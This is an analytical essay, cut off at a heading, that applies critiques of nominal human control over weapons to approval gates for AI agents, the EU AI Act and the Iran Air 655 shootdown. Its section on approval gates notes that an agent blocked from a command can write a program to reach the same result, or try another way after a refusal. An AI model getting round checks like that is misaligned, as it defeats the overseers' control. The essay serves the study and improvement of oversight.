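# What critiques of human control over weapons teach about human oversight of AI agents

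## The critique of human control over weapons

Human control over an automated system often means that a person must agree before the system acts. In armed forces, an officer approves a target that software has proposed. Civilian law has a related idea called human oversight, in which people monitor, check, correct or stop an AI system. The EU AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. AI agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as files, browsers and accounts. They often contain approval gates, which are points where the agent must stop until a person allows the next action or plan.

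Requiring a person to approve each strike, or each action of an AI agent, guarantees only a record that somebody agreed. Any further benefit depends on whether the person would notice a bad proposal and could do something about it. One measure of this is the catch rate, the share of wrong or dangerous actions that a reviewer stops. Control is nominal when a person formally approves actions but has little power to change the outcome, and the catch rate may then be close to zero however many approvals are recorded.

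Much of the criticism of nominal control comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, specifically from science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make technologies, use them and build practices around them. Some of this criticism applies only to killing, but a good part concerns the position of the person approving a proposal, which is much the same whether the proposal is to launch a missile or make a bank transfer.

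### How machines came to propose targets

Militaries first automated weapons to keep up with faster targets. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) traces this history in air defence from the years between the world wars, when faster aircraft left gunners less and less time to work out where to aim. In the Second World War, the US Navy's Mark 14 gunsight corrected automatically for the distance an aircraft would travel before the shell arrived, but a gunner still followed the aircraft by hand. Supersonic jets and guided missiles then cut the available time further. After anti-ship missiles sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat in 1967, the United States developed Phalanx, a ship's gun that in automatic mode detects incoming missiles and fires on them within preset limits. Manufacturers had built more than 850 by 2017. Automation also spread to video analysis, because surveillance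 drones produced more video than analysts could handle. In April 2017 the US Department of Defense announced Project Maven, a programme to label objects in that video by machine learning. *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (Suchman, 2020) describes an initial training set of 150,000 images that people had labelled by hand in 38 categories, with the results meant to feed into Air Force targeting. In both cases, people increasingly checked what a machine had found instead of finding targets themselves.

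### Suchman's argument

In April 2016, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, briefed a UN meeting of experts in Geneva on autonomous weapons. Her paper, *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (Suchman, 2016), begins with the rule in the laws of war that fighting parties must distinguish civilians from combatants and may attack only combatants.

No soldier can apply that rule by looking up a definition. The 1949 Geneva Convention calls for common sense, and a 1977 protocol defines a civilian essentially as anyone who is not a combatant. Fighters often wear no uniform, and some are wounded or trying to surrender. The rule works anyway because the people who apply it can read the situation in front of them and decide whether its conditions hold, which the rule cannot do for them. Suchman calls the rule's openness "strategic vagueness" and counts it as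 a strength, since any general order or plan depends on it.

She argued that a machine needs the conditions spelled out in advance and without ambiguity. Engineers can do this on an assembly line, where they arrange the surroundings to suit the sensors, but not in combat, where the opponent tries to defeat any assumptions about how he will behave. She concluded that weapons which select and attack human targets without further human intervention cannot comply with the law, and that states should prohibit them.

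This is the most dated part of the argument. Suchman wrote in 2016 that there was no evidence of progress in giving machines this kind of awareness of a situation, and she repeated the assessment in a chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, edited by Bächle and Bareis (2025). An AI agent in 2026 takes a loosely worded instruction and acts on it among files and websites that nobody described to it beforehand, so it is hard to maintain that it runs only on conditions its designers wrote down. Suchman's reply is that learning systems still depend on the data available to them, and acting on a vague instruction also differs from acting on it correctly. But a reader who finds the claim about machines outdated can still accept most of what follows.

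The next step in the argument is a distinction between correct and reliable software, drawn by David Parnas, a computer scientist who criticised the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Software is correct when it does what its specification says, which engineers can verify and test in simulation. Its reliability in use depends on whether the specification fits the world in which it will run. Engineers can establish this only through repeated trials under realistic conditions or experience with the system in service. Nobody could rehearse a nuclear attack, and Suchman gives this as one of the reasons why the programme ended.

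An agent may propose a wrong action even when its software is working perfectly, in which case the approver will see no error message and nothing odd in the log. Suppose someone tells an agent to clear out duplicate files, and it proposes deleting every file that shares a name with another. The agent has followed a reasonable reading of the instruction. The approver can catch the mistake only by comparing the proposal with the files themselves, and a summary such as "delete 214 duplicates" does not help with that.

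In a 2020 article, Suchman applies the same distinction to the word "accuracy". She argues that claims about precision weapons conflate whether a weapon hits its designated target with whether that target is someone the law permits soldiers to kill. Better guidance improves the hit rate but not the choice of target. Her evidence is a tally by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism of 3,341 people killed in drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015. It lists 52 (1.6%) as high-value targets, 534 as civilians and 190 as children. The remaining 2,565 (76.7%) are listed only as "other".

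Suchman reads these figures as a sign of indiscriminate killing. They do not quite establish that, because "other" means the category is unknown, and an unknown share of those people may have been lawful targets. But the figures do undercut the idea that human control of targeting solves the problem of identification. Such drones are at the human-controlled end of the range of weapons, since operators control the targeting manually, yet three-quarters of the dead still have no public classification.

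Putting a human in control of a weapon does not guarantee the capacity to judge a target. Suchman and Weber (2016) argue in *Human–machine autonomies* that the debate has used too small a unit of analysis. They trace the concept of autonomy through the philosophical traditions behind artificial intelligence, early cybernetics and later robotics, and reject the idea that a single person or device possesses it. Suchman's Geneva paper describes autonomy as "a capacity enabled by particular configurations of people and technologies". A human-machine configuration is the arrangement of people, devices, rules and tempo that makes some actions possible and others not.

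In a hypothetical case, an intelligence officer receives a proposed target with the underlying footage, has an afternoon to examine it, can telephone someone who knows the area, and regularly sends proposals back. The same officer then moves to a post where proposals arrive every minute as coloured boxes on a map and the commander asks what the delay is. The officer could exercise judgement in the first post but cannot in the second, even though the officer's training and the software are the same. Both posts would pass a check for human approval alone.

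Suchman pays special attention to tempo in her briefing. Judgement takes time, and automation shortens the time available, partly because each side automates to keep up with the other. She therefore worries that some weapons could make meaningful human control impossible, even with people still at their posts, which would be worse than bypassing it. "Human-machine teaming", the usual proposal for combining the strengths of both, works only to the extent that designers leave enough time for people to do their part.

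If tempo and superior officers belong to the configuration, so do procurement, doctrine and politics, and it is not obvious where to stop. Suchman's chapter in Bächle and Bareis extends the demand for control from the operation of weapons to the decision to go to war. Its main case is Katharine Gun, the British intelligence translator who in 2003 leaked an American request for help in spying on UN delegates before the invasion of Iraq. Suchman asks whether meaningful control might include refusing to deploy a weapon at all. This is a fair question, and it also applies to civilian agents, since an organisation can decide that an agent should not have access to its payment system. But someone who has to assess an approval gate on a deadline needs a boundary, and the STS writers give no rule for drawing one.

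### Sharkey's five levels of control

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons express these concerns as a demand for "meaningful human control", a phrase the organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. They want people to keep informed and effective control over the use of force, beyond a formal sign-off. The word "meaningful" is meant to block the claim that any form of oversight is enough. In 2016 Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, writing for Article 36, gave the example of a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates that they should, without clearly understanding what is happening. They held that this person is not exercising control in any substantive sense.

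Official assurances tend to focus on whether a human authorises the use of a weapon. In November 2014 a British minister told the House of Lords that in UK operations a human assessed every target and authorised every release of weapons. This may have been entirely true, but it leaves out how long the assessments took, what the assessors could see and how often they said no.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who has campaigned for a ban, proposed a scale that describes the division of work between human and machine in more detail. The table gives his five levels as Suchman's 2025 chapter reports them. The last column is an analogy, because Sharkey wrote only about weapons.

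| Level | Division of work | Meets Sharkey's minimum? | Nearest arrangement in an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Yes | A person decides on an action and has the agent carry it out |
| 2 | The program suggests several targets and a person chooses | Possibly | The agent offers alternative plans and a person picks one |
| 3 | The program selects the target and a person must approve before the attack | No | The agent proposes one action and waits at an approval gate |
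| 4 | The program selects the target and a person has limited time to veto | No | The agent goes ahead unless a person interrupts |
| 5 | The program selects the target and attacks without a person | No | The agent runs unattended |

Sharkey's objection to level 3 is surprising because nothing happens at that level without a person's approval, which sounds to most people like a strong safeguard. The objection is that the person may approve a target without examining it. Someone choosing between several targets has to look at them to find the differences, but someone given a single target can simply accept it. Psychologists call this error automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. People assume the machine's solution is correct and do not look for information that contradicts it. Refusing also takes more effort than approving, because approval takes one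 click, while a refusal needs a reason that the approver has to find without help.

Bode and Watts add that in air defence, when a missile is seconds away, hesitating amounts to a decision. A rule that a human must approve the attack (level 3) therefore becomes, in practice, a short opportunity to object (level 4). Even within their study, the standard terms are used inconsistently. They class required approval as "on the loop", meaning that the person supervises and reacts, but elsewhere they describe an operator who must approve the launch as "in the loop". Readers therefore learn very little from the phrase "human in the loop" in a product description.

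Sharkey's verdict on level 3 is too hasty as a general law. The scale records who does what in which order, but on Suchman and Weber's reasoning, order is only one feature of a configuration. An approver with ample time, separate information and a habit of refusing might well catch more than someone choosing between three bad options. The collapse into a veto also does not carry over neatly to AI agents, because most of them will wait at an approval gate until someone responds. The pressure on their approvers comes from the number of requests, and it leads to approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person is asked to approve many mostly harmless actions. Level 3 is best treated as a reason for suspicion, which examining how a particular gate performs can confirm or dispel.

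### What happened to control in air defence

Most of the argument so far rests on concepts and single cases. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, two scholars of international relations, looked for evidence from practice. They chose air defence because it is old and widespread. At least 89 armed forces operate systems that can detect, track and engage airborne threats with varying amounts of human involvement. Few people regarded these systems as a problem. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty, suggested in 2020 that systems such as Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to fall within meaningful human control, since they work within tight limits, target munitions rather than people and let a human override them.

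The first part of the study catalogues 28 air defence systems, used by at least sixty states, and describes their automated features and how successive upgrades changed them. Bode and Watts had no direct measure of human control, so they used response speed and the number of targets a system can track or engage at once as substitutes. The second part examines four systems in depth through five cases in which they shot down the wrong aircraft. Three were airliners (Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020), and two were friendly military aircraft that American Patriot batteries hit in 2003.

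They found that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision, and that the remaining job was both minimal and "impossibly complex". Operators have little to do for long stretches, then must work out within seconds what the system's conclusion is, what data it is based on, and whether it might be wrong.

Bode and Watts say that control became "meaningless" here in two senses. In a specific decision, control lacks significance because the speed of the system, the complexity of its tasks and the demands on the operator prevent deliberation. Control has also come to mean less over the decades, as each upgrade handed another task to the machine and slightly reduced the human role. On their reading, armed forces gradually came to treat this reduced role as appropriate without any public debate, while diplomats in Geneva were discussing future weapons.

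From the failures they derive three conditions that an operator needs in order to exercise meaningful control:

- functional understanding, meaning a grasp of how the system works and reaches its targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses, such as a tendency to misclassify what the radar has picked up;
- sufficient understanding of the situation in which the system is operating;
- the capacity to scrutinise the machine's decision instead of over-trusting it.

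Bode and Watts mention the possibility of aborting an attack only after these three conditions, and introduce it with an "of course". By contrast, descriptions of human oversight often mention a stop button first. Without the three conditions, the operator can stop the system but has no good way of telling when to do so. Bode and Watts want international law to make the conditions hard limits on what states may build. They say stringent training is necessary but will not be enough. In their view, operators today are unintentionally "set up to fail", which is close to what Madeleine Elish has called a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled.

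Bode and Watts selected the four systems because the systems had failed and failures leave unusually full accounts of what the operators did. The case studies therefore show ways in which control breaks down, but not how often it does, since nobody has counted the engagements in which an operator rightly overruled the machine. The catalogue relies on open sources, and response time indicates how long a person has to act, not what the person does in that time. The claim about a creeping norm is the most interesting and the hardest to prove. Armed forces would offer the simpler explanation that missiles got faster. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said in 2019 that artificial intelligence was the only answer given present speeds and reaction times. Even if he is right about missile defence, the three conditions may still go unmet, in which case it would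 be inaccurate to call the operator's role control.

### Where the talks on autonomous weapons stand

Meaningful human control is still a demand rather than a legal requirement. States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called on states to agree on rules by 2026. They repeated the appeal in August 2026, and no action had followed by then, according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026). On 18 November, during the convention's review conference in Geneva, the ICRC again urged states to act to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force" (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

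The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, was enough to block the mandate under the consensus rule. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law already covers the technology. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had counted 98 states in favor of a treaty, though JURIST says that figure includes states that were only open to negotiating one.

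Delegates agreed on a compromise in which a group of governmental experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and only then will states decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Designers of civilian oversight who hope to borrow a binding definition of meaningful human control from this convention will have to wait until at least the end of 2028.

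## What civilian law and agent products ask of the human overseer

The EU AI Act already contains binding rules on human oversight, so civilian oversight does not have to wait for the weapons talks. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. Article 14 sets out what the provider must make possible for an overseer, and Article 26 sets out what the deployer must do.

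The EU AI Act does not cover the weapons that Suchman, Sharkey, and Bode and Watts wrote about. Article 2(3), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems that anyone sells or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The Act's explanatory notes, called recitals, give the reasons. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, national security is the member states' responsibility under the EU treaties, and public international law already governs defence.

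The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. The Act does not cover software that analyses drone footage for an army, but it does cover the same software once a police force uses it for ordinary criminal investigations. According to a Verfassungsblog post on the Act and security law, this boundary is likely to cause problems because national and public security are difficult to tell apart in practice.

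### What Article 14 requires of the provider

Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants, a bank buys it, and a recruiter at the bank reviews the rankings. The company is the provider, the bank is the deployer, and the recruiter is the overseer. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk use.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the article's five paragraphs as they stood on 27 July 2026, after this year's amendments. Under paragraph 1, the provider must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. "Effectively" is the most useful word in the article for anyone worried about nominal control, since a recruiter who clicks "confirm" 300 times in a row is hardly overseeing effectively. But the article contains no measure of effectiveness,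 such as a minimum catch rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes a range of tests that might develop, from simple checklists, which could pass the bank's arrangement as soon as the screen had a reject button, to expensive experiments on whether oversight works.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight matters particularly for risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The recruiter is therefore the last safeguard, left with the errors that testing and better data failed to remove, and there is no reason to expect these to be easy to catch.

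Paragraph 3 ties the amount of oversight to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, such as a display of the reasons for a low score. It can also give the deployer measures to carry out, such as a weekly check of fifty rejected applications. Either kind is enough if it fits the risks, so the provider can pass much of the work to the deployer, as long as it identifies the measures before the system goes on sale.

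Paragraph 4 contains the core of the article. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers are able, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) to remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) to interpret the system's output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist;
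- (d) to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) to intervene in its operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Abilities (a) to (c) concern what the overseer knows, and (d) and (e) concern what the overseer can do. The list is better than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests, because it asks for more than a stop button. Its weakness is that the provider only has to enable these abilities. A company that ships a manual, a warning about over-reliance and an override button can argue that it has done so, even if no recruiter ever overrides a ranking. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) warns of a considerable risk that providers will treat ability (b) as only a duty to notify.

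Paragraph 4 also does not require a person to approve each output. The bank might comply by letting the software sort applications by itself while the recruiter monitors the results and reverses the bad ones. Requiring the recruiter to approve each output might not be enough alone, since a person can have the power to refuse a proposal without understanding the system or its output.

Only paragraph 5 requires prior approval, and it applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in camera footage against a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Since police and border forces are obvious customers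 for this technology, the exemption could exclude a large share of the uses the rule would otherwise cover.

How much the second person adds depends on how "separately" the two reviewers judge each match. If each would catch 80% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, 4% get past both (0.2 × 0.2). But if both look at the same blurred image and trust the same confidence score, they will tend to miss the same cases, and as many as 20% could get through.

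### What Article 26 requires of the deployer

The software company cannot give the recruiter the standing to refuse a ranking or the time to examine one. Those depend on the deployer, which is the bank she works for. Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters because an override button does not protect an employee whose manager dislikes overrides. "Support" could plausibly include enough time, access to the original applications and a colleague to consult, but the article does not define it.

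Deployers must also take appropriate measures to use the system according to the provider's instructions. In principle, the provider could use those instructions to protect the overseer, for example by stating that one person should review no more than twenty applications an hour, and the bank would have to take that limit seriously. But under paragraph 3, the deployer remains free to organise its own resources and activities when it implements oversight measures, so the bank could reply that staffing is its own decision. The provider also has little commercial reason to set such a limit, because it makes the product look slower. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that workload and working environment contribute to automation bias and that the deployer controls both, yet the provider has the explicit duty to make overseers aware of the bias.

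The other duties in Article 26 mostly concern what happens around the individual decision:

- The deployer must monitor the system. If it has reason to think that use according to the instructions presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents.
- It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them, and see that any input data it controls is relevant and representative.
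- An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a system in the workplace, and a deployer must tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them.
- Public authorities must check that the system is in the EU database before they use it.

The logs could help in judging oversight, since a record of every override would let the bank calculate how often its recruiters disagree with the software. Article 26 expressly requires the bank to keep the logs, but not to calculate this rate.

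Article 26 adds an outside check on the use of facial recognition on recorded footage in criminal investigations. When police use it for a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person, they must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. The request goes to a judicial authority, or to an administrative authority whose decision is binding and subject to judicial review. Police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

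### Dates, guidelines and the draft standard

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both. The duties will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the recruitment software, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. They will apply to systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

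Even then, the rules will not cover many systems. A system that is on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the bank installs the recruitment software in November 2027 and the software's design never changes significantly, Articles 14 and 26 may never apply to it.

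Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

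DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German standards body's edition of a draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. DIN took public comments on it until 7 October 2026. The draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has no separate category for prior approval of every decision, although the part on biometric identification covers technical means of blocking results that nobody has reviewed. Someone designing an approval gate for an agent may therefore find that the standard was written for a different kind of oversight.

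The Commission must also produce guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, and the amended Act lists Article 26 among the subjects they must cover, alongside Article 14. These guidelines had not yet been issued in May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which cover only which systems are high-risk.

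### When an agent counts as high-risk

Laux and Ruschemeier report a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The Act has no special category for agents, but the Commission explains in an FAQ that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose AI models are sufficient to cover them.

An agent can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product's conformity. Or its use may appear in Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. The classification depends on the agent's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation.

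Many coding agents fall outside both routes. Writing and testing software is not a use on the list, and a coding agent is normally a tool for making a product, not a component of it. This holds even if the agent could erase a company's customer database with one command. The Act classifies systems by the field in which people use them, so it may not require human oversight of an agent that can do great damage, even though it requires oversight of a simple program that sorts CVs.

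Under the draft guidelines, a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost any use and does not consistently exclude high-risk ones. Forbidding recruitment use in the terms of service does not change this if the advertising shows the agent screening applicants. Splitting the work between several agents does not avoid the classification either. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high-risk under EU AI Act* (2026) reports that agents count as part of a decision-making system if they supply it with data and influence its decisions.

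The draft comes closest to the STS critique on the effect of adding a person. According to the draft, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a provider cannot obtain a lower classification for a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". This is because, in Arthur Cox's summary, human involvement does not change the system's purpose or area of use. Human involvement can still support an exemption under Article 6(3), for instance by helping to show that the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but the Commission reads these exemptions narrowly.

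Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's obligations. If the bank sets an ordinary office agent to rank applicants, it may have to meet Article 14 as well as Article 26. All of this rests on draft guidelines, whose consultation closed on 23 July 2026. As DLA Piper (2026) notes, the guidelines are not binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

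### Meaningful involvement under the GDPR

The test in data protection law is what people actually do with an automated system's output, whereas Article 14 is mainly about what the system enables them to do. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities issued in 2018, a company cannot avoid the article merely by having an employee sign off each decision. The involvement must be meaningful, not a token gesture, and must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. In 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit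 agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

### How an approval gate works

Where the Act does not require oversight, the vendor largely chooses an agent's approval prompts. These prompts also work differently from the review of a ranking, because an agent takes actions.

The language model inside an agent cannot delete a file or send an email by itself. It can only produce text, including requests to use a tool, which developers name tool calls. The program around the model, often called the harness, carries out these requests. An approval gate sits between the request and the action, and a typical one works like this:

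1. The model proposes a tool call, for example a command to delete a folder of old logs.
2. The harness compares the call with a list of rules. A rule can allow the call, block it or make the harness ask the user.
3. If the harness has to ask, it pauses and shows the user the call, sometimes with a short explanation by the model.
4. The user agrees, refuses, or agrees to this and all similar calls in future.
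5. After a yes, the harness runs the call and returns the result to the model, which proposes its next step. After a no, the model learns of the refusal and may try another way.

The user takes part only in step 4, and only for the calls that the rules refer to them. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls in an afternoon, of which the rules allow 170, block 5 and refer 25 to the user. Even a user who examines all 25 perfectly cannot catch a mistake among the 170. Whoever writes the rules therefore has much of the control. That may be the vendor, a company administrator or the user, who adds a rule each time they choose "always allow".

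Simple rules check the wording of a call, which is a poor guide to its effects. A rule might allow the command "npm test", which runs a software project's tests. What the command does depends on a script in the project's files, which the agent may have just rewritten. Blocking commands has the same weakness, since an agent that may not use the delete command can write a small program that deletes the same folder. Some products add sandboxes or automated checks for this reason.

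Of the abilities in Article 14(4), a gate mainly provides (d), the power to disregard an output, for the action awaiting approval. Reversal and safe stopping are harder for an agent than for the bank's software. The recruiter can restore a rejected applicant to the list before anyone sends a letter, but nobody can reliably recall an email the agent has already sent. If someone presses stop while an agent is moving 400 invoices between two systems, the agent halts with some invoices in each. Whether that state is safe depends on what the accounting department does next.

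Many agents can also ask the user to approve a plan. The agent first investigates without changing anything, then writes down the steps it intends to take, and the user approves or amends them before the work begins. For example, an agent that has to move customer records to a new database might plan to back up the old records, copy them, compare the number of records in each database, switch the application over and delete the originals. A user who reads this plan can see that matching counts do not prove that the copies are intact, and can ask for a better check before the agent deletes anything.

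If the same user approved actions individually, they might see the deletion only as the fortieth prompt of the day, a single command that names a table. The command is more exact than the plan, but the prompt may no longer show how the agent checked the copies. Approval of a plan covers what the agent intends to do, but nothing holds the agent to it unless the harness or a person compares later tool calls with the plan. A user who approves the plan and then separately approves the irreversible steps sees both the plan and the exact commands, but must make at least two decisions.

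### The three conditions beside the five abilities

The table compares Bode and Watts's three conditions for meaningful control with the abilities in Article 14(4). Three more rows cover stopping, time and workload, which matter in their account but are not among the three conditions.

| What the operator needs | Nearest provision in the AI Act | What the provision leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Functional understanding of the system and its weaknesses | 14(4)(a), capacities and limitations; 14(4)(c), interpreting output | Little; the Act is less explicit about how the system reaches its decisions |
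| Sufficient understanding of the situation | 14(4)(a) in part, monitoring the system's operation | Independent information about the case in hand |
| Capacity to scrutinise a decision instead of over-trusting it | 14(4)(b), awareness of automation bias; 14(4)(c); 14(4)(d), power to override | Evidence that overseers actually find errors |
| Ability to abort | 14(4)(d) and (e), override and stop | Little, though a safe state may be hard to define for an agent |
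| Time to deliberate | None expressly | A minimum time for each decision |
| Manageable workload | 26(2) perhaps, "necessary support" | A limit on the number of cases or prompts |

The match is good for knowledge of the system but weaker for knowledge of the situation. Ability (a) covers noticing when a system behaves oddly, but the recruitment software may be working as intended when it marks down an applicant for a two-year gap in employment. The recruiter needs to know the reason for the gap, and has to get it from the application or the applicant.

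Time and workload are the larger omission. If the recruiter has two and a half hours for 300 applications, she has thirty seconds for each, even if the bank has given her excellent training and a clearly labelled override button. A court could well decide that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" at that speed, or that "necessary support" includes enough hours. But someone would have to bring the case, and the articles contain no figure they could cite. The draft standard comes closer, with headings on reaction time, overload and testing for automation bias. However, DIN says it is intended primarily for organisations that place systems on the market or put them into service, and it is the bank that sets the recruiter's timetable.

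## Describing the whole arrangement around the approver

The same person may be able to exercise judgement in one post and not in another, so the first check is to describe the whole human-machine configuration before judging the approver. In a statement to UN exchanges on military AI, Bode (2026) likewise warned against relying on the "simple presence" of humans.

### Seven questions

An assessor can describe a configuration by answering seven questions in writing, preferably before anything has gone wrong:

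1. Who chose the goal? A goal such as "close cases quickly" rules out some proposals before the system makes any.
2. Who built and tuned the system? This includes the people who prepared the training data and decided which errors to tolerate.
3. Who set the thresholds and defaults? These determine which cases reach a person and what happens if that person does nothing.
4. What sets the tempo? It may be the speed of a missile, the length of a queue or a manager's target.
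5. What does the approver see? The answer should also cover what the approver could find out with a click or a phone call, and what is out of reach.
6. What happens after a yes, and after a no? It matters how fast the action follows, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the system may try again in another form.
7. Who can change each of these things?

The last question also suggests where an assessor can stop tracing causes, which the STS writers leave open. The assessor can follow each answer back until reaching something that nobody involved could change before the next use. For a warship, the assessment would include the display software and the standing orders but not the width of the strait.

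### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracks many aircraft and ships at once and guides missiles towards them. The fullest record is the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Aegis had recorded its own data and many of the crew's button presses, so Fogarty's team could compare what the system showed with what the crew believed.

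| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Type of aircraft | Nothing, since Aegis could not identify types | An Iranian F-14 fighter |
| Transponder code | The code that Iranian controllers had given the flight | A military code associated with F-14s |
| Altitude at launch | About 12,950 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
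| Route | Inside its airway, about 3.4 nautical miles from the centre | Off the usual line and moving into an attack position |

The crew's memories of these facts were unreliable. One supervisor remembered seeing an altitude of 7,800 feet when the aircraft was six miles away. Fogarty's team found that the aircraft was at that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, while it was falling into the sea. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* showed that the first official account repeated the crew's version, including the dive. Anyone answering the seven questions after a failure should therefore use logs as well as interviews.

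The belief that the aircraft was an F-14 began with a single reading. An operator queried its transponder, a device that answers radio signals with a code, and saw a code that Iranian F-14s were known to use. But his equipment picked up replies from a set distance, which he had to adjust by hand as the aircraft approached. He left the distance set near the airport at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. The Iranian air force shared that airport with airliners, so the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

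Even without this mistake, the airliner would have been a suspect. Crews of American ships in the area had a standing rule to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Commanders also had more freedom to fire than in early 1987. Bode and Watts explain that the United States loosened its rules after an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark that May and killed 37 sailors. The Stark's captain had watched the jet and decided not to engage it.

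The displays made the innocent explanation harder to see. The large screens in front of the captain of the Vincennes, Will Rogers, could not show altitude in real time, so anyone who wanted it had to check a small console read-out. One screen showed the airway as a single line, although it was 20 nautical miles wide, and Rogers treated the aircraft's distance from the centre line as a sign of hostility. The crew had a timetable of commercial flights, but this one had left 27 minutes late. They also sent repeated warnings on distress frequencies and took the lack of a reply as a further sign of hostility. The pilot was busy with his climb and was probably not listening to those frequencies.

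Rogers learned of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, one of his guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment off the desks. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers had less than a minute for the actual decision.

Each delay in firing left Rogers with a harder version of the same choice. He had permission to engage at 20 miles but held off because the ship had detected no electronic emissions that would confirm a fighter. The aircraft kept closing at five or six miles a minute, and the ship's defences became less effective inside ten miles. The first missile left the ship 17 seconds after he turned the firing key and hit the airliner 21 seconds later.

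### Operator error or configuration

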